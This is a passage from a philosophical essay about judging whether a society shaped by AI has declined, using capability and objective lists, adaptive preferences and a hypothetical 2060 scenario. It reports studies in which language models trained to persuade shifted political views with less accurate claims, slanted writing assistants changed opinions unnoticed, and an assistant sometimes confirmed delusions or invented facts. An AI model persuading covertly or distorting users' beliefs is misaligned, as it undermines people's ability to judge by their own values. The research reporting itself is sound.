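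The intersection approach seems to be a compromise, since the observer could treat both generations' weights as acceptable and conclude only what follows from both. Tungodden and Vallentyne object that this brings the problem back, because any set of positive weights agrees with dominance. They are right if the observer also accepts each generation's judgment of its own situation, but the observer can avoid the contradiction by applying the intersection to those judgments too.

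The earlier generation was sure that it was better off with (6, 8) than it would have been with (9, 5). An observer who uses the intersection of both generations' weights cannot agree, even though the judgment is about the earlier generation's own life, because the later generation's weights give the opposite result. But the observer can still rank some mixed changes. If the society had moved from (6, 8) to (7, 3), its health would have risen by one point and its political control would have fallen by five. The value of its situation would have fallen from 22 to 13 under the earlier generation's weights and from 20 to 17 under the later generation's, so the change is a decline under both.

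### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Giving up the remaining condition, continuity, can make the other three consistent. For example, an observer could rank societies by the total of their scores and use each generation's priorities only to break ties. Since (6, 8) and (9, 5) both total 14, the observer would rank that pair by each generation's priorities. But (6.1, 8.1) totals 14.2, so the observer would rank it above (9, 5) even for the later generation, which strongly prefers (9, 5).

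Ranking societies by thresholds gives up continuity in a less arbitrary way. Suppose a society needs at least 5 for health and 6 for control, and any society that meets both thresholds ranks above any that misses one. The earlier society, with (6, 8), meets both. The later one, with (9, 5), has too little control, so it ranks lower however healthy its members are. This follows the spirit of Nussbaum's rule against offsetting.

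The rule produces sudden jumps at the threshold. A society with (6, 6) meets both minimums, so it ranks above one with (10, 5.9). If the first society's control falls by a tenth of a point, it has (6, 5.9), and the second society dominates it. Tungodden and Vallentyne find absolute priorities of this sort implausible, because a large enough gain in one good should make up for a small enough loss of another. Someone who thinks of political control as a right may reply that rights are supposed to work like this, because people who narrowly lose an effective vote have still lost it.

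Still, the result depends on where the threshold is. If the minimum for control were 5 instead of 6, the later society would meet both thresholds and the rule would not rank it below the earlier one. People who agree that there should be a threshold but place it one point apart could therefore disagree about whether the society had declined.

Thresholds also do not solve the original problem for changes that do not cross them. If the minimum is 4 for each item, both societies and all the other states in the six-step argument are above it. If the observer again ranks these states by dominance and each generation's priorities, the contradiction returns.

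### Falling short and declining

A threshold is better suited to a different question, which is whether people have too little. Lukas Meyer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice between generations, explains how a threshold can define harm. On this notion, an action harms a person only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or allows the person to be below the threshold, or brings the person into existence below it.
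2. The person would not have been in that state if the agent had not acted with respect to them at all.
3. The agent, if unable to avoid causing such harm, has failed to minimise it.

The first condition does not mention how well off the person used to be, so a person can meet it without ever having become worse off. Having too little is therefore not the same as having declined. A shortfall is a fact about a society at one date, whereas a decline is a relation between two dates. With a threshold of 4 for each item, all the following combinations are possible:

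| Change | Does the later society fall short? | Has it declined, using one list for both dates? |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) to (5, 7) | No | Yes, since both items fell |
| (3, 2) to (3, 3) | Yes, on both items | No, it has improved |
| (6, 8) to (5, 3) | Yes, on control | Yes, since both items fell |
| (6, 8) to (9, 5) | No | Dominance does not settle this |

A country where women have never been able to vote falls short on political control, but it has not declined in this respect. A society can also begin to fall short while its scores stay the same because, as Sen notes, people may raise the minimum they consider acceptable as their society becomes richer.

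A shortfall need not be a harm either, because Meyer's other two conditions for harm require an agent who caused or allowed the shortfall and who could have done better. If a volcanic eruption ruins a country's harvests, its people may not have enough to eat even though nobody has harmed them. An observer can therefore claim that a society has fallen short or declined without first finding somebody to blame.

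### Which decline claims survive?

A claim about a single item is the easiest to defend. "Political control has fallen from 8 to 5" requires a way to measure control and a reason to include it on the list, but no weights. Sen recommends reporting living standards item by item, and gives the example of China and India in the early 1980s. Life expectancy was about 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine between 1959 and 1961, and its citizens had less access to news. Readers learn more from these facts than they would from an overall ranking. The facts also proved more reliable than the national income figures, which implied that India had been much richer than China in 1960, contrary to every other account of the period.

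Stronger claims need more support:

| Claim | When it holds | Example, starting from (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| The society has declined in one respect | A listed item has fallen | (9, 5), in political control |
| The society has declined overall, whatever the weights | At least one item has fallen and none has risen, with the same list applied to both dates | (5, 7) |
| The society has declined overall despite a gain | Every acceptable set of weights ranks the later state lower | (7, 3), on both generations' weights |
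| The society has declined by the earlier generation's priorities | The earlier generation's own weights rank the later state lower | (9, 5) |
| The society has fallen below an acceptable minimum | An item was at or above its threshold and is now below it | (9, 5), if the minimum for control is 6 |

The claim about the earlier generation's priorities is true of the move from (6, 8) to (9, 5), but a resident of the later society can make an equally true claim about the later generation's priorities. The two claims are compatible, so neither can settle whether the society has declined overall.

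The claim about an acceptable minimum is often the most useful in politics, since people who cannot agree on how to weight the items may agree that everyone should have at least a certain amount. But to establish an overall decline, the observer must also show that no gain in health could make up for the shortfall in control.

To call the move from (6, 8) to (9, 5) an overall decline, an observer must therefore defend either that rule or a set of weights on which control always counts for more than health. Evidence that people with less control are likely to lose their better health as well would help, because the later health score would then be less secure than it looks. Without such evidence, the observer can say that people have become healthier and less able to govern themselves, but would have to leave the overall comparison open.

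## Can a changing society redefine the list?

The observer can call the move from (6, 8) to (9, 5) a loss of political control only by assuming that political control is on the list at both dates. By 2060 the residents may have removed it because nobody misses it. Whether the observer should accept that revision depends partly on why nobody misses it.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. The political theorist Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who wants some grapes, cannot reach them and decides that they are sour. On Elster's account, people do this without noticing, because wanting what they cannot have is painful. He rules out adaptation when someone wants a thing and is free either to have it or to go without, since necessity cannot then have shaped the want. This test doesn't rule it out for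 the residents of 2060, who are content without an effective say in government but are not free to have one. Their contentment may therefore be adaptive, though this doesn't prove that it is.

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, thinks Elster's account covers too much. Children who wish they could fly like birds soon drop the idea, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Both cases have the structure of the fox and the grapes, and both changes are probably for the best. Elster was more interested in feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that he needs a theory of which goods people have a right to in order to distinguish the serf's case from hers. The philosopher Serene Khader builds something similar into her definition, which Robeyns discusses in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. For Khader,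 a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would probably not have arisen in better ones.

An observer can call the residents' contentment adaptive in this sense only if they already believe that political control is an important good. So adaptation cannot be the reason for keeping political control on the list. If there is another reason for keeping it, adaptation can explain why the residents' contentment is weak evidence against it.

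Residents under thirty-four have never had an effective vote, so they are unlike Elster's fox, which wanted the grapes before deciding they were sour. Sen's version fits them better because it includes lifelong habituation. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) observes that deprived people may take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible. This is a sensible way to avoid constant disappointment, but it also means that measures of happiness or fulfilled desire hardly reflect their deprivation.

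His best-known evidence comes from Bengal. In 1944, the year after the great famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent". Widows in India tended to be particularly deprived of food and health care, so their answers were probably a poor guide to their health.

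One weakness of the comparison is that it relies on what was generally true of widows, not on medical examinations of these widows. Some of them may also have felt ill but thought it improper to tell an official. Either way, a government that relied on the answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers. An observer whose list included health would instead have weighed people and counted deaths. The main reason to use a list is that it can reveal losses that the people concerned do not report.

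### Judgements about the list can adapt too

The philosopher L. W. Sumner and the political scientist Keith Dowding think this advantage may be an illusion. Somebody has to decide which capabilities go on the list, whether by private reflection or public discussion. If habit and low expectations distort what people say about their own satisfaction, they could also distort what people say about the list.

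Two of the Indian women Nussbaum describes make the objection more convincing. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She always thought the abuse was painful and bad, so a satisfaction survey would have picked it up, but she lacked the idea that she had a right not to be abused. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion, and she did not think this was wrong. If someone had asked the two women to help draw up a list of what everyone is owed, Vasanti might have left out safety at home, even though she was unhappy without it.

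Robeyns describes how a group whose upbringing has given its members low aspirations may democratically choose a list that omits a capability because they believe it is out of reach, even though a change in society could bring it within reach. Clark likewise warns in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach as well as for the theories it was supposed to replace.

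Adaptation also makes it harder to distinguish losing a capability from choosing not to use it. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. A record of their capabilities would show that they had the opportunity, but not that some of them had learned not to consider it.

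Judging a list still differs from reporting satisfaction. A judgement about a list concerns everyone, and other people can ask for the reasons behind it. A widow who says that her own health is fine may still agree that widows should eat as well as widowers. Sumner and Dowding's objection therefore means that a list needs some protection of its own, but it does not make a list equivalent to a happiness survey.

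Seeing adaptation everywhere would also be a mistake. Clark, writing about development studies in 2009, found only limited support for it in the available evidence. Khader warns that outsiders often misread people's situations, for example by treating a lack of options as a psychological problem or by missing a deliberate trade-off. The residents of 2060 might have thought about it and decided that longer lives were worth a weaker vote. An observer who attributed all their objections to adaptation would be ignoring their reasons. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) takes up the related worry that dismissing people's strongly held preferences calls their rationality into question.

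### Three routes of drift

The meaning of a list can change with the society it is meant to judge, even if its wording stays the same. Nussbaum's affiliation item requires that people be able to live with others and care about them. Suppose that the share of adults with a close human friend falls from 60 to 30 per cent by 2060, while another 40 per cent have only an AI companion. Affiliation has then risen to 70 per cent if officials count AI companions, but halved if they do not. Evidence on whether companions relieve loneliness would help but could not settle the question, because the item concerns caring for someone as well as being comforted.

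Reinterpretation is sometimes legitimate. A society can reasonably count people with hearing aids as able to hear, and Nussbaum reasonably extended protection from discrimination to sexual orientation. But her revision made the standard harder to meet, because it required protecting more people, whereas accepting AI companions in place of friends makes it easier. When a society's score rises only because officials have changed what counts, they should have to explain why the new thing serves the purpose of the old one.

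A society can also keep the item and reset its threshold. Suppose the minimum for political control in 2026 is 6 out of 10, which requires that voters can replace their lawmakers. In 2045 the legislature lowers the minimum to 4, which requires only that anyone can complain to the AI system that drafts the laws and receive a reasoned reply. If the society then scores 5, it has fallen below the old minimum but meets the new one.

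Nussbaum's theory leaves room for this. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* quotes her as saying that each nation may set its thresholds, within certain limits, "in keeping with their history and traditions". By 2060 a nation's history includes the decades in which AI systems took over its lawmaking. She also wants basic entitlements to be safe from the whims of temporary majorities, but the majority in 2060 may be lasting and its view carefully considered. Her limits would presumably rule out a threshold of zero, but they would have to be much more specific for us to tell whether 4 is too low.

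The last way a society could redefine the list is for an overlapping consensus to re-form around fewer items. Suppose that in 2026 utilitarians support an effective vote because voters catch bad laws, and many religious believers support it because they feel responsible for their neighbours. By 2060 AI systems make fewer bad laws than parliaments did, so the utilitarians lose interest in voting, and the believers have come to see politics as a distraction from worship. Neither group has misread anything, and each may have changed its mind for a respectable reason. But they no longer agree in supporting political control, so it drops off the list, leaving nine items.

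A historian who compared the two documents would notice the missing item at once and the lower threshold soon afterwards. The reinterpretation would be much harder to find because it would leave the text unchanged and appear only in the rules officials used for counting.

### Freezing the list

The simplest way to protect the list from redefinition is to fix its items, their meanings and their thresholds in 2026 and judge 2060 by them. This makes the baseline depend on a favoured date again, and the residents can ask why that date should be 2026 rather than 1926.

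A list fixed in a given year would preserve that year's mistakes. Nussbaum (2001) points out in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that her list contains many things that people over the ages preferred not to grant to women, and many that women did not want for themselves. In most past centuries, a committee fixing such a list would have excluded women from politics.

The old list can still be useful as a record. Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, because people buy different things from one decade to the next. They can price both the old and the new basket of goods in an earlier and a later year. An observer could similarly score 2026 and 2060 on both the old list and the revised one. A decline on both lists would not depend on the revision. If the decline appeared only on the old list, the observer would have to defend the removed item on its merits, and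 the residents would have to explain why they removed it. Scoring on both lists makes drift much harder to overlook, though it does not prevent it.

### Tying the items to agency

Another remedy is to list only what people need to act at all. Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must value what acting requires, which would support such a list. People may stop wanting a vote, but they will need food whatever they believe, and they need some freedom from coercion to pursue whatever they want. A culture that taught its members to be content with hunger would not make them better able to work or travel.

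The drawback is a much shorter list, as Claassen and Düwell's similar test showed. The observer would have secured the baseline by removing most of the items the residents were likely to dispute.

Agency can be reinterpreted as well. A man might let an AI assistant choose his job, answer his friends' messages and plan his evenings, approving each suggestion with a tap. He acts voluntarily and for a purpose on a loose reading of agency, but hardly acts at all on a stricter one. If most people lived this way, they would have a motive to prefer the loose reading. Tying the items on the list to agency therefore slows their redefinition, particularly for bodily needs, but does not prevent it.

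### Asking how the revision came about

Some revisions are corrections rather than drift. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the people who made the revision could compare the old arrangement with the new one, could object with some chance of being heard, and could have reversed course if they had wanted to.

A village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, is a fairly good case. Nussbaum talked there with severely malnourished women who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government awareness programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. The women had lived both ways and could compare them, and nothing prevented them from going back to their old habits. They told her that they were cleaner now, and they would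 not have chosen to return. This counts against critics who call such programmes brainwashing.

The fact that the women would not go back is not enough evidence by itself. In Heathwood's thought experiment, an eccentric billionaire offers a pill that makes people want a new life and stop missing the old one, and people who took it would not go back either. But the pill removes their old attachment without giving them any reason to drop it, whereas the women learned things about food and hygiene that they could check against their own health.

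The residents of 2060 do less well on all three questions. Those under thirty-four can read about effective elections but have never voted in one. Everyone is free to complain, but the complaints change little. To reverse course, they would need the political control they have lost. This last problem is specific to political control. If the residents had dropped play from the list by mistake, they could put it back once they noticed. People who lose the power to change how they are governed also lose the best way to show that they accept it, which is to keep an arrangement they could have ended.

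None of this proves that political control was worth keeping. A belief can be true even if people came to hold it in a bad way, so the three questions only help the observer judge how much weight the residents' agreement deserves. The observer also has to answer them for 2026. Some people then had lived under both dictatorships and democracies, and voters in many countries could support parties that promised to weaken their parliaments. But plenty of others had grown up with elections and never thought much about the alternatives. The convictions of 2026 therefore do somewhat better on the three questions than the residents' agreement does, but still not well.

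Residents might reply that comparing, objecting and reversing are democratic values presented as neutral ones, and to some extent they are. But even a believer in rule by the wise has a reason to ask whether people's praise for their rulers is informed and free, since otherwise it is no evidence of whether the rulers are wise.

### When AI systems help to form the consensus

People have always changed one another's minds, and a consensus is no worse for having grown out of argument. AI matters here because a few systems could take part in a very large share of a society's conversations. Researchers have begun to measure how much conversations with AI change people's views.

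The largest of these studies, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it how to argue did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

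When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained. If the largest average effect faded at the same rate, about six points would be left. That is modest for one conversation, but people in 2060 might have several a day.

Effects in real election campaigns were smaller in the United States and larger elsewhere. In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points.

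People in these experiments knew they were discussing politics with a machine, but influence can be less obvious. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. In a follow-up published in 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on issues such as the death penalty, with more than 2,500 participants. Most people did not notice the slant, and warning them about it did not remove the effect. This influence is hard to object to because the suggestions appear as the next few words of a person's own sentence.

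The experiments measured opinions about particular policies and candidates, which are probably easier to change than a conviction about whether ordinary people should govern at all. Most lasted minutes, and none shows what happens over thirty years. But the language models they used were well behind the best ones by late 2026, so later systems may have larger effects than these experiments measured.

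The size of the effect may matter less than whether assistants influence people in the same direction. If one person's assistant argues for stronger parliaments and a neighbour's argues against them, the effects could largely cancel out, and both people may end up better informed. If nearly everyone uses assistants that lean the same way, a shift of a few points can add up across a population, and people will have trouble noticing it because their friends' views are shifting too. The later consensus would be especially weak evidence if the companies or officials who controlled the assistants had gained power from the change.

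The evidence would be much better if some places had kept the old arrangement. Suppose one province still had effective elections in 2060, and its residents used assistants with a variety of political leanings. If people who left seldom missed their vote, and people who moved there saw little point in having one, the observer from 2026 would have a serious reason to think that less had been lost. If the newcomers began to vote and then refused to give up voting, the contentment of people elsewhere would look more like that of the Bengal widows.

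## What losses would the lists record in a society shaped by AI?

The residents of 2060 are hypothetical, but by late 2026 AI had already begun to change how people work, learn and socialize. Several writers have used capabilities to judge such changes. Most were assessing a particular tool or policy, so their methods need some adapting to support claims about a whole society.

### Capability theory applied to AI

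Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, hold that an AI tool is ethically troubling when it restricts one of Nussbaum's central capabilities. To judge this, they look at conversion factors, the conditions a person needs to turn a resource into a real opportunity. A bicycle greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but adds very little in a desert. Other conversion factors are personal, such as being able to read, or social, such as whether the neighbours approve of girls staying at school. A medical chatbot might therefore improve the health of a patient who reads well and lives near a clinic, but do nothing for someone in a remote village who cannot read.

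Technology can also affect capabilities less directly. Ratti and Graves note that telemedicine may cut costs but change how patients and doctors deal with each other, and that social media have influenced what people think a personal relationship is. The second effect is a form of drift, because social media have changed the meaning of "affiliation", a term an observer would use to judge them. Ratti and Graves propose auditing AI tools for their effects on capabilities, but an auditor who assessed each tool separately could miss a loss to which each contributes only a little.

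London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, had already put the approach into symbols, building on Sen's notation. What a person $i$ manages to do and be is

$$b_i = f(x_i;\ s_i, c_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the resources she has, $c_i$ is her personal characteristics, such as good eyesight, $s_i$ is the relevant conditions of her society, and $f$ is the way she uses her resources. Her freedom, $Q_i$, is the set of all the results she could reach by choosing differently:

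$$Q_i = \{\, f(x_i;\ s_i, c_i) : x_i \in X_i,\ f \in F \,\}$$

Here $X_i$ contains the bundles of resources within a person's reach, and $F$ contains the ways of using them. Suppose an old woman can no longer see well enough to read. A voice assistant expands $X_i$, and $Q_i$ then includes hearing the newspaper read aloud and ordering her own groceries.

London and Heidari argue that a system assists a person only if it helps with plans that matter to her and respects her claim to a basic minimum in each sphere of life. They distinguish assistance from unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination, which can look similar from outside. If an assistant quietly leaves biscuits off her order because its maker thinks she should lose weight, she may become healthier. A record of her health would show only the improvement, much as a record of opportunities missed what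 was wrong with ordering Sen's Natasha to go out.

### An index that could rise while control fell

The United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, is devoted to AI. It describes the goal of development as letting people live lives that they value and have reason to value. It treats people's choices and agency as central, and includes a chapter on who holds power over AI.

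The Human Development Index, which the programme publishes with each report, is much narrower. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

$$HDI = (I_{health} \times I_{education} \times I_{income})^{1/3}$$

The health score depends on life expectancy, the education score on years of schooling, and the income score on national income per head. The 2025 overview calls the income dimension "work", but a country could get the maximum score on it even if robots did every job.

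In an invented country, people live to 78 on average, adults have had 12 years of schooling, children can expect 16, and income is \$40,000 a head. Its scores for health, education and income are 0.892, 0.844 and 0.905, which give a Human Development Index of 0.880. By 2060, life expectancy has reached 85 and income \$75,000, the levels at which the health and income scores reach their maximum of 1. Schooling has not changed. The index is now 0.945, and it would be the same if the country had lost its parliament, because it measures only health, education and income.

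This is a limitation of the index, not of the report. UNDP also surveyed people in 21 countries and found that older respondents were more likely than younger ones to expect AI to reduce their control over their lives. Younger people may understand the tools better, or they may have less experience of managing without them. The survey did not measure how much control people actually had.

Growth in the index slowed from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and UNDP connects the slowdown with the pandemic and the crises that followed. UNDP projected that the index's global value would rise less in 2024 than in any earlier year of growth since records began. Chatbots spread during the slowdown, so an observer could easily mistake them for its cause.

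### When does an unused capability become a lost one?

London and Heidari treat $c_i$ and $s_i$ as constants. This is reasonable for judging what one device does for one person this year, but AI could change both over several decades.

A doctor might read scans with the help of an AI system for ten years and give her patients good diagnoses throughout. In the first year she could also have read the scans alone, so she had an unused capability, like the devout person who fasts with food in the cupboard. By the tenth year she may no longer be able to. If so, her $c_i$ has fallen, and an option has dropped out of $Q_i$ without anyone taking it away. She might not find out until the system fails.

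An unused capability is not yet a lost one, but it can become one after years of disuse. We can tell them apart by asking what it would take to start again. Someone who has not ridden a bicycle for twenty years needs an afternoon. A surgeon who stopped operating might need years of supervised practice, and if every possible supervisor had stopped too, practice alone might not be enough.

Some lost skills hardly matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and academic collaborators, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. These people can still find their way, which is what the skill was for. The researchers consider the loss of a skill disempowering only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging it by one's own values, or acting on those values.

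The example is convincing for a driver in a city, but a little less so for a sailor who can find land only with satellites that somebody else can switch off. The sailor still has the capability, but holds it less securely than a colleague who also has a sextant and can use it. An observer who records only whether people can find their way today will miss that difference.

The other constant, $s_i$, changes when other people make different choices. Suppose fourteen people belong to a Sunday football team. If three of them choose to do something else, the remaining eleven can still play. If a fourth also chooses to leave, the other ten lose the capability to play for the team, although nobody has forbidden football and they want to play as much as ever.

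If all fourteen players drift away because they prefer other things, it is harder to say what has happened. None of them can now get a game just by turning up, so each has lost an option. Together, though, they could bring the team back next Sunday if they wanted to. Nussbaum assigns her capabilities to individuals, which favours counting this as a loss. But it would be odd to mourn an option that everyone gave up gladly and could restore with a few phone calls. The loss becomes more serious as the team becomes harder to bring back, for example once the council has built on the pitch.

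Under these lists, the loss of an option counts against a society only if the option served a listed good and nothing else has replaced it. Many options disappear without making a society worse. Hardly anyone can send a telegram now, for example, but anyone with a phone can send an urgent message over a long distance.

### Four cases

Suppose four changes happen separately, with everything else staying as it was.

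In the first case, paid work disappears but incomes are secure. Nussbaum's 1997 list includes a right to employment, which people would have lost. Her later list includes only the right to seek employment on equal terms, which people would still have even if nobody could find a job. Reading the item so literally would defeat its purpose. Siapka (2026), in *AI as threat or friend to workers?*, quotes a fuller description of what the approach values, which is working as a human being, using practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. People would no longer have that opportunity in a job. But Siapka also argues that leisure is a capability, that it gives people time for politics, and that automation is welcome where it replaces dangerous or dehumanising work.

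Rawls's list would record a narrower range of occupations and more leisure. On Fletcher's list, the result would depend on how people spent their time, since they can achieve things without being paid but may not do so. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that after the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929, borrowing from the village library fell by about half over two years, although people had far more time to read. The villagers had also lost most of their income, so their experience shows little about what people with secure incomes would do.

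In the second case, AI companions replace human friends. People who could have friends but prefer companions keep the capability for affiliation. Those who still want friends lose it when too few other people are interested, as in the case of the ten footballers. Both groups keep Rawls's freedom of association. On both Fletcher's list and Finnis's, the decline in friendship counts as a loss from the start, even when people prefer companions, though Fletcher would weigh any extra pleasure or happiness against it. All this assumes that an AI companion is not itself a friend. If friendship requires affection on both sides, whether that assumption holds depends on whether such systems can feel affection.

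In the third case, people let AI assistants make their judgements for them, including which job to take, how to settle a quarrel and whom to vote for. Finnis counts directing one's own life by reason as a basic good, so his list would record a loss immediately. Fletcher's list has no such item, but it does include achievement, and people may achieve less by their own efforts. Nussbaum's list protects the opportunity for practical reason, so it would record no loss of that kind as long as people could still decide for themselves.

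Rawls put freedom of thought on his list because citizens need it to form and revise a view of what is worthwhile. In this case they have as much of that freedom as ever but are losing the ability that made it useful. That ability belongs to the person and is not a social good, so the list does not record its decline, just as it did not record the new disease that shortened lives.

In the fourth case, living standards rise while human votes and labour stop influencing institutions, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts. Nussbaum and Rawls would both count this as a loss, and neither would accept higher living standards as compensation. Fletcher's and Finnis's lists need not show a loss. Reichlin's might, because it includes freedom.

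| Case | Central capabilities | Primary goods | Objective lists | Human Development Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work disappears, incomes are secure | Loss of meaningful work, gain in play | Fewer occupations, more leisure | Depends on what people do instead | No change |
| AI companions replace friends | No loss until willing friends are hard to find | No loss | Loss of friendship, perhaps more pleasure | No change |
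| People hand judgements to assistants | No loss until they could not judge for themselves | No loss | Loss of practical reasonableness (Finnis), perhaps of achievement (Fletcher) | No change |
| Living standards rise, votes and labour lose influence | Loss of political control, gain in health | Loss of effective political liberties, gain in income | Gains only, on Fletcher's and Finnis's lists | Rises |

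Two differences between the lists explain most of this pattern. Objective lists cover how people live, so they record a change in behaviour immediately, but they sometimes count a change as a loss when people chose it freely and could reverse it. Capability lists cover what people could do, so they avoid that mistake but record a loss late. By the time nobody can find a friend or make a decision unaided, the loss may be very hard to undo. The second difference is that some lists concern justice and others concern wellbeing, and a person can have a good private life under institutions that ignore her.

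An observer can record both behaviour and opportunity, for example how many people have friends and how easily a person without any could make some. If fewer people had friends but making them was as easy as before, that would suggest that people's preferences had changed. If friends also became harder to make, that would be more worrying. Most existing studies measure only what people do or how they feel.

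### Companions, assistants and loneliness

AI companionship is already common among young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Around 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

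If everyone should have at least one such friendship, about 7 per cent of these young people fell below that threshold. A single survey cannot show whether friendship has declined, because it has no earlier data for comparison.

The young people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Surveying the same people again a year later helps a little in separating these explanations. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had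 lower wellbeing.

These associations were weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part in the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues also measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, in the second survey, so they could not distinguish someone who turned to a chatbot after his friends moved away from someone who saw his friends less because he used a chatbot.

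Only an experiment can separate these explanations properly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and socialised less than the others.

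Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so the trial does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness. Lonelier people may have talked for longer. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the changes over the month could have come from the season or the holidays.

In a more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. They also had more contact with people in person, by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. Their working time, mood and overall wellbeing did not change measurably.

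About four in five of these people had used AI socially at some time, but about 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships or personal reflection made up about 3 per cent of the topics in the conversations that the researchers collected. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues. Such people may have lost some company because they stopped asking others for small favours, even if they never chose a machine over a friend.

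The trial supports a causal claim better than the surveys do, but not a very general one, because everyone in it was willing to give up AI for \$40 a week, and people who depend on it heavily might have refused. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86 per cent of the two-week group finished the main study, compared with 74 per cent of the other group. Zhao and colleagues found that their results held when they adjusted for the difference in completion rates.

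On Fletcher's list, this is weak evidence of a small loss, if less contact eventually means fewer or weaker friendships. On Nussbaum's list, the result is rather encouraging, because people found somebody to ask within two weeks, which suggests they had the opportunity all along. But the researchers took AI away from a few hundred people whose relatives and colleagues carried on as before. The trial could not show how easily people would find company if everyone around them had spent ten years getting out of the habit.

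Companies that study what users choose may be slow to notice any of this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that records of choices mix lasting values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. If someone's social ties weaken while she scrolls, a company studying her choices would see only evidence that she likes scrolling.

### Handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people were letting an AI assistant make judgements for them. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025, so that researchers did not have to read private messages. They checked for the risk that Claude would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values.

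Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have confirmed a delusion or invented facts, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more frequent, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three dangers, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. Some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them more or less unchanged, and came back to ask what to say next.

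The classifiers found signs of actual, not just potential, harm in some conversations. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some of these users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. They regard the figures as minimums because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

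Users' own ratings were not much of a safeguard. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with more potential to disempower users got higher approval than average. The share of such conversations also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have begun submitting ratings.

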